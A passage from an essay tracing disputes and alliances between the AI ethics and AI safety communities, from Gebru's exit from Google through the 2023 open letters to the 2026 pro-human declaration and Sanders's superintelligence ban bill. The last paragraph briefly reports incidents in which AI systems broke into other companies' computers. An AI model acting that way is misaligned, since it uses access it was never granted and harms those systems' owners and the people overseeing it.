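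Swoboda and colleagues' analysis is most convincing on investment, where ChatGPT is an obvious rival cause. Critics need only one of the four effects, because any one could be enough to distract a legislature. A lack of evidence that talk of extinction causes an effect isn't evidence against it, particularly when hardly anyone has looked. Swoboda and colleagues support their view with the same search and grant data discussed above and in the account of donors, so their paper isn't independent confirmation. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.

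Both sides cite SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill. Swoboda and colleagues treat the veto as evidence that catastrophic risk did not take over lawmaking. Bareis and colleagues cite the bill as a case of the existential risk narrative shaping policy, and report critics' complaint that such proposals steer debate towards speculative threats. Both can be right, because a legislature can pass laws on deepfakes and still spend months of the same session on a bill that never becomes law.

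The record from late 2023 is also mixed on whether existential risk crowded out the concerns of ethics researchers. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". At Britain's safety summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that countries could better handle bias and misinformation through their own laws and existing international processes.

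Some people reply to the distraction claim by comparing AI with the environment, where few complain that climate change distracts from bird conservation. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because most environmentalists accept that climate change is serious and so have little reason to resent the attention it gets, while the AI communities disagree about whether the larger danger is real.

That disagreement affects what counts as a distraction, because moving attention from bias to extinction is a distraction only if extinction deserves less attention than it gains. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible will consider even one hearing on it a waste, while someone who thinks it is likely will want more hearings even if other subjects get less time. Researchers can use experiments and search data to test whether attention moved, but not whether it should have.

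### From five minutes to a career

None of the experiments tested a book. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five headlines, Field's experts read for less than five minutes, and Kestin and Soares's audience listened for an hour. A 100,000-word book takes nearly seven hours to read at 250 words a minute. It has room to answer objections, and readers may discuss it for weeks with friends or a campus group. But people who finish a long book about extinction were probably interested already, so a book's effect isn't simply a headline's effect multiplied by the extra hours. None of the four studies followed up with participants later, so even the small effects they found may have faded within days.

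Averages also hide large changes in a few readers, which matter most for a research field. Suppose a book leads three of every 1,000 readers to work on AI safety and leaves the rest unchanged. Even if those three moved by two points on a five-point scale, the average would rise by only 0.006, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. Yet at that rate, 100,000 readers would produce 300 new researchers, as many as the whole technical field was estimated to have in 2022. A null result among 87 experts is therefore almost no evidence about whether *Superintelligence* changed careers.

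Editors and legislators also differ from ordinary readers in that a small change in one person's priorities can alter what thousands of others see. A fairer test would recruit journalists or legislative staff, send them randomly chosen briefings, and count which subjects they took up over the following months. Participants would need to have a fixed number of pages or hearings to fill, so that choosing one subject meant leaving out another.

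## Alliances and quarrels in public

Open letters, new organisations and bills can show who was willing to work with whom, because people put their names to them in front of their colleagues. Most have exact dates, so readers can check whether a popular account came before or after an alliance or quarrel.

### A dispute with Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics research team. They wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with the linguist Emily Bender, Bender's student Angelina McMillan-Major and several Google colleagues. The paper criticised the large language models that Google and others were building. Managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and in early December she announced on Twitter that Google had fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Fortune (2023) later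 reported that Google had fired her, partly because of the paper.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first objects to the energy that training takes, since the people most exposed to climate change seldom benefit from the models. It also objects that text from the web over-represents some groups. OpenAI, for example, had trained an earlier model on pages that Reddit users linked to, and about two thirds of Reddit's American users were men. The paper adds that collections of that size are too large to document properly. Finally, it warns that readers take fluent text as a sign of understanding, when it argues that a model is a "stochastic parrot" that only stitches words together according to how they tend to combine. It gives the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

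Gebru's dispute was with her employer, not the AI safety community, and it was not about extinction. Reporters made the dispute much bigger, though they did not start it. Karen Hao, who later wrote *Empire of AI*, described the unpublished draft in *MIT Technology Review* within days, three months before the paper appeared at FAccT. Few conference papers have had so many readers before publication. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, and FAccT then suspended the company's sponsorship. ChatGPT would probably have drawn attention to the paper two years later anyway, but by then its authors were already well-known critics of the industry.

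### Effective altruism becomes the target

Gebru criticised the safety community's donors in a *Wired* essay, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'", published on 30 November 2022. FTX had gone bankrupt less than three weeks earlier, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the day the essay appeared. Gebru argued that rich donors had funded organisations that promised to make powerful AI safe, and that these organisations had then built the kind of model she had criticised at Google.

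Bankman-Fried's heavy investment in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 are well documented, but their effect is harder to determine. Google had built large language models without these funders, so the technology would probably have arrived in some form. The funders may have affected who built it and how quickly.

The hostility predated the essay. *Vox* had described it that summer, and Scott Aaronson had noticed it in the same month as the essay. But the essay gave the ethics side a named opponent when the FTX scandal had made effective altruism familiar to people who had never heard of AI alignment.

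Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres then widened the charge. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres had once supported longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks. Torres explained the acronym to general readers on the website Truthdig in June 2023, and the two published a full paper in *First Monday* in April 2024. Although the popular version came first, the same people were behind both, so journalism did not give researchers a new idea in this case.

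"The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, traces the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to twentieth-century eugenics, and argues that discriminatory attitudes survive among the people pursuing it. Some of the connections are real. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But the origin of a belief doesn't determine whether it is true, and people can worry about losing control of machines without having read any transhumanists.

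Eli Sennesh and James Hughes replied in 2023 that the account resembled a conspiracy theory and ignored the left-wing branches of these movements. Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that the label lumps together people who disagree. Brennan's objection seems strong, because the label covers both people who want to build superintelligence quickly and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop everyone from building it. A legislator therefore couldn't tell from the label whether someone would support a ban.

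The other, stronger part of the argument is about engineering. Engineers can test a speech recogniser because someone has specified which recordings it must handle. Nobody can write such a specification for a system that is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can establish that it is safe. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Many safety researchers would accept the premise about testing but add that companies are building general systems regardless, so someone should study how to control them.

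### Three texts in 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in the last week of March 2023. Its signers asked whether people should automate even fulfilling jobs, build minds that might replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation, and wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reprints the passage.

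| | Pause letter | "Stochastic Parrots" response | Extinction statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Late March | 31 March | 30 May |
| Signers | Over 1,000 at first, including Musk and Russell | The paper's four listed authors | Over 350 at first, including Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton |
| Dangers | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | Exploited workers, synthetic media, concentrated power | Extinction |
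| Request | A six-month pause and new rules | Transparency, accountability, better labour practices | Treat the risk as a global priority |

The researchers whose paper the letter cited agreed with more of it than its reception suggests. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as supporting several of its recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021. They also agreed that technology executives should not make these decisions alone. The letter's signers had asked for audits and for companies to be liable for harm, while the researchers' response demanded that companies answer for what their products produce. A legislator could have combined the proposals from both documents in one bill, except for the pause.

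DAIR and the signers disagreed about what causes the harm. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes it to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The signers had written about risks from systems with "human-competitive intelligence" and cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support. Gebru replied that the paper warns against describing systems that way. ForkLog quotes her complaint: "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?"

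She was right about the citation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing someone meant only that the person endorsed that one sentence, but the cited researchers rejected that sentence. The same footnote cited *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0*, *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem*. The letter's writers evidently saw the popular books and an ethics paper as support for one conclusion, as Christian might have hoped, but the ethics researchers refused to join this common cause.

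The response was flawed too. It described the letter as addressing none of the harms already under way, although the signers' first question was whether to let machines flood people's information channels with propaganda and untruth.

Critics also objected to the institute behind the letter. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, they called it a "longtermist organization" that looks forward to "radically enhanced posthumans". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that the Musk Foundation was one of its major donors, and quoted Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The signature list didn't help the institute's credibility. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the list had included false entries for Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and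 for Xi Jinping, and the institute began verifying new names afterwards.

Reporters spread the disagreement faster than the agreement. Fox Business put "Fearmongering" in its headline, although the quotation below it began with praise for parts of the letter. Someone who saw only the headlines would have thought the two sides had nothing in common.

The extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety organised, is a single sentence of 22 words. It compares extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and doesn't mention bias, labour or any other harm from existing systems. Goudarzi (2023) reported that the signers included Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither had signed the pause letter, which would have required their companies to stop training their next models, whereas the statement required nothing of them. Russell and the AI pioneer Yoshua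 Bengio signed both, but a signature on the statement is much weaker evidence of a shared programme than one on the letter.

Gebru's departure from Google came up again that May, when CNN interviewed Hinton, who had just left the company to speak about the danger of AI. Asked about colleagues who had left before him, he answered that their concerns were less existentially serious than the prospect of machines taking over. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, who had helped organise protests when she worked at Google, publicly criticised Hinton for not supporting those colleagues. The interview made it public that a dispute between an employer and its staff had become part of the argument between the two communities.

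### Four ways to treat a rival field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh offer a way to classify such exchanges. They rate engagement with the other field and integration of its concerns, each from 1 to 4. Scores below 3 count as low, and the combinations of low and high give four modes. The last column of the table applies their scheme to public texts, which they did not do themselves.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Research papers | Public example from 2023 |
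| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | The "Stochastic Parrots" response |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | The extinction statement |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | The pause letter |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | Toner and Arnold's list of shared measures |

The response belongs under confrontation, even though it accepted some of the letter's proposals. To score 3 for integration, a text must argue that the two fields' concerns are connected, and the response argued that one set of concerns was obscuring the other. The pause letter is harder to place. It lists propaganda, jobs and loss of control together, but cites an ethics paper without addressing its content. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of this danger in coexistence, where people can invoke the other side's concerns as cover without changing their own priorities.

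None of the modes is always best. Confrontation can reveal whose evidence a field treats as authoritative, but it can also turn into accusations about motives. Disengagement lets people continue technical work, but it leaves caricatures in place, such as the idea that all safety researchers are longtermists. Coexistence helps the two fields present a united front to regulators, but problems that fall between them may get no attention. Bridging requires people to state their disagreements and then work together on particular problems, for example by designing a test that serves both fields.

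Confrontational research papers come mostly from the ethics side. They make up 1.48% of ethics papers (about 26) and 0.34% of safety papers (about six). The classified papers include a critique by Gebru and Torres. The difference doesn't show that safety researchers are more polite, because the study did not cover forums and social media, where much of their writing about ethics researchers appears. A field that publishes social criticism will also produce more papers that criticise.

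Confrontation and bridging papers are also more alike than their names suggest. About 44% of each discuss the danger of catastrophe while debating how to frame it, compared with 21% of coexistence papers. People who argue in print have read at least some of the other side's work. The "Stochastic Parrots" response addressed the pause letter's claims in more detail than the letter's signers had addressed their critics' claims.

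### Proposals to join the fields

Scholars proposed a reconciliation before most of these quarrels. In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum described "presentist" and "futurist" factions in AI, and argued that the more important division was between people who build AI for its intellectual interest and people who build it to benefit society. On that view, the two factions belong on the same side. He suggested encouraging researchers to care about AI's social effects, studying how to make any AI system more beneficial, and making policy for all of AI at once.

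Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, made a similar case in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. A year later Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone criticized the distinction between "near-term" and "long-term" research because it mixes up four things: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are and how extreme. A researcher can study a present system with extreme effects, such as one that helps to make weapons, or a distant effect that is almost certain, such as a change in the kinds of jobs people do. Much of the later argument about "present harms" and "future risks" does not separate these four things.

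All three proposals appeared before Christian's *The Alignment Problem* came out in October 2020, so the book can't have started the attempt to join the subjects, though it brought the idea to far more people. The proposals also show that the division was already visible in 2018, well before Gebru left Google.

Officials sometimes joined the subjects without a shared theory. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", something different groups can use together while understanding it differently. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered civil rights, lost jobs and biological security under the same few adjectives. Officials working on discrimination and officials working on weapons could both support the order without accepting each other's idea of what "safe" means. This is coexistence, one of the four modes, and its usual weakness is that somebody still has to decide which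 kind of safety comes first when money is short.

The institution that most explicitly tries to bring AI safety and AI ethics together so far is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count it among the efforts to create a mixed community. Russell, its founder and president, had written one of the popular books, *Human Compatible*, but he was already a leading computer scientist with a research centre and a wide network. His standing in the field therefore explains the association at least as well as the book does. The association's name is also weak evidence that the two communities are mixing. Better evidence would be a programme committee drawn equally from both, or joint papers that members would not otherwise have written.

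### The pro-human movement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Bengio and Hinton signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, according to Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). The institute's summary of the first signers also names five Nobel laureates, business celebrities such as Richard Branson, and actors, but nobody known mainly for research on bias or labour.

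The signatures are therefore evidence that safety researchers allied with well-known people on the political left and right, but not that the safety and ethics communities allied with each other.

The statement came a month after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which also called for a halt. The book may have brought in some signers, but the idea for the statement didn't have to come from it, since the institute had been organising letters on the subject since 2015 and in 2023 had asked for a pause.

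A broader text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), followed in March. It sets out 33 principles, and 908 individuals and 313 organisations have now signed it. The institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), lists Bengio, Russell, Bannon and Whittaker among the supporters, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the consumer group Public Citizen. Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute with Kate Crawford and has the clearest link to the ethics community of the prominent supporters.

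The principles cover much of what Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors had demanded in their response three years earlier. Companies would have to label synthetic content, explain failures and accept legal liability, and people would gain rights over their data. But the response had also called for an end to exploitative labour practices, and no principle deals with the workers who label data. Nor does any principle mention bias or discrimination by name.

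The preamble's criticism of "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity is more surprising, because Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors had accused the institute itself of favouring something close to this. Religious conservatives, whose support the institute needed, had their own long-standing objections to transhumanism, so the criticism doesn't mean that Gebru and Torres persuaded anyone at the institute.

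Many signers must be endorsing the document's general direction rather than all 33 principles. If one potential signer in 50 objected to each principle, independently of the others, only 0.98³³, or about 51%, could accept them all. Hardin counts the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American union federation, as a supporter. But in a supplement that it alone issued, the institute backs "the spirit of the Principles" and adds demands missing from the shared text, including collective bargaining, civil rights protections and safeguards against discriminatory outcomes.

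In September 2026 the institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reported that the speakers included religious leaders, parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, and both Bannon and the left-wing senator Sanders. The programme covered both harm to children from existing products and the loss of control over future ones. That is more than the two communities managed in 2023, though speakers can share a stage without dealing with their differences.

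### Who backed the ban?

Eight days later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also prohibit systems with "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design weapons, deceiving people or modifying themselves.

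The record of endorsements for this bill is much shorter than the list of people who signed the 2025 statement. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, names two supporters from AI companies: a safety researcher at OpenAI, and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders had announced the bill three weeks earlier in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which names no endorsing organisations. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that it wanted "a more measured approach".

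One endorsement does connect present and future harms. In its petition *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the environmental group Food & Water Watch tells Congress that leading AI scientists see a greater than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. It also accuses AI companies of ruining communities with polluting data centres. Like Garrison Lovely in *Obsolete*, the group connects the harms by blaming the same companies for both. Researchers don't usually count environmental groups as part of the AI ethics community, but energy use was one of the complaints in "Stochastic Parrots".

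Sanders had tried to combine more concerns in a bill six months earlier, in March. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would have stopped the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect working families, privacy, civil rights and the future of humanity from AI. The official summary of the September bill doesn't mention jobs, privacy or civil rights. The March bill is better evidence of an attempt to join the two communities' causes, although the September bill attracted more attention from people who fear extinction.

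Neither the announcement nor the summary of the September bill mentions a book. Sanders did cite news coverage, saying that "nearly every day, there is a frightening new story" about companies losing control of their technology. His office listed incidents in which AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. The companies had acknowledged the incidents themselves, so reporters passed the news to politicians and voters but did not create the alarm. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had also called for a slowdown that month, which would have given Sanders an opening even without a popular book about extinction.
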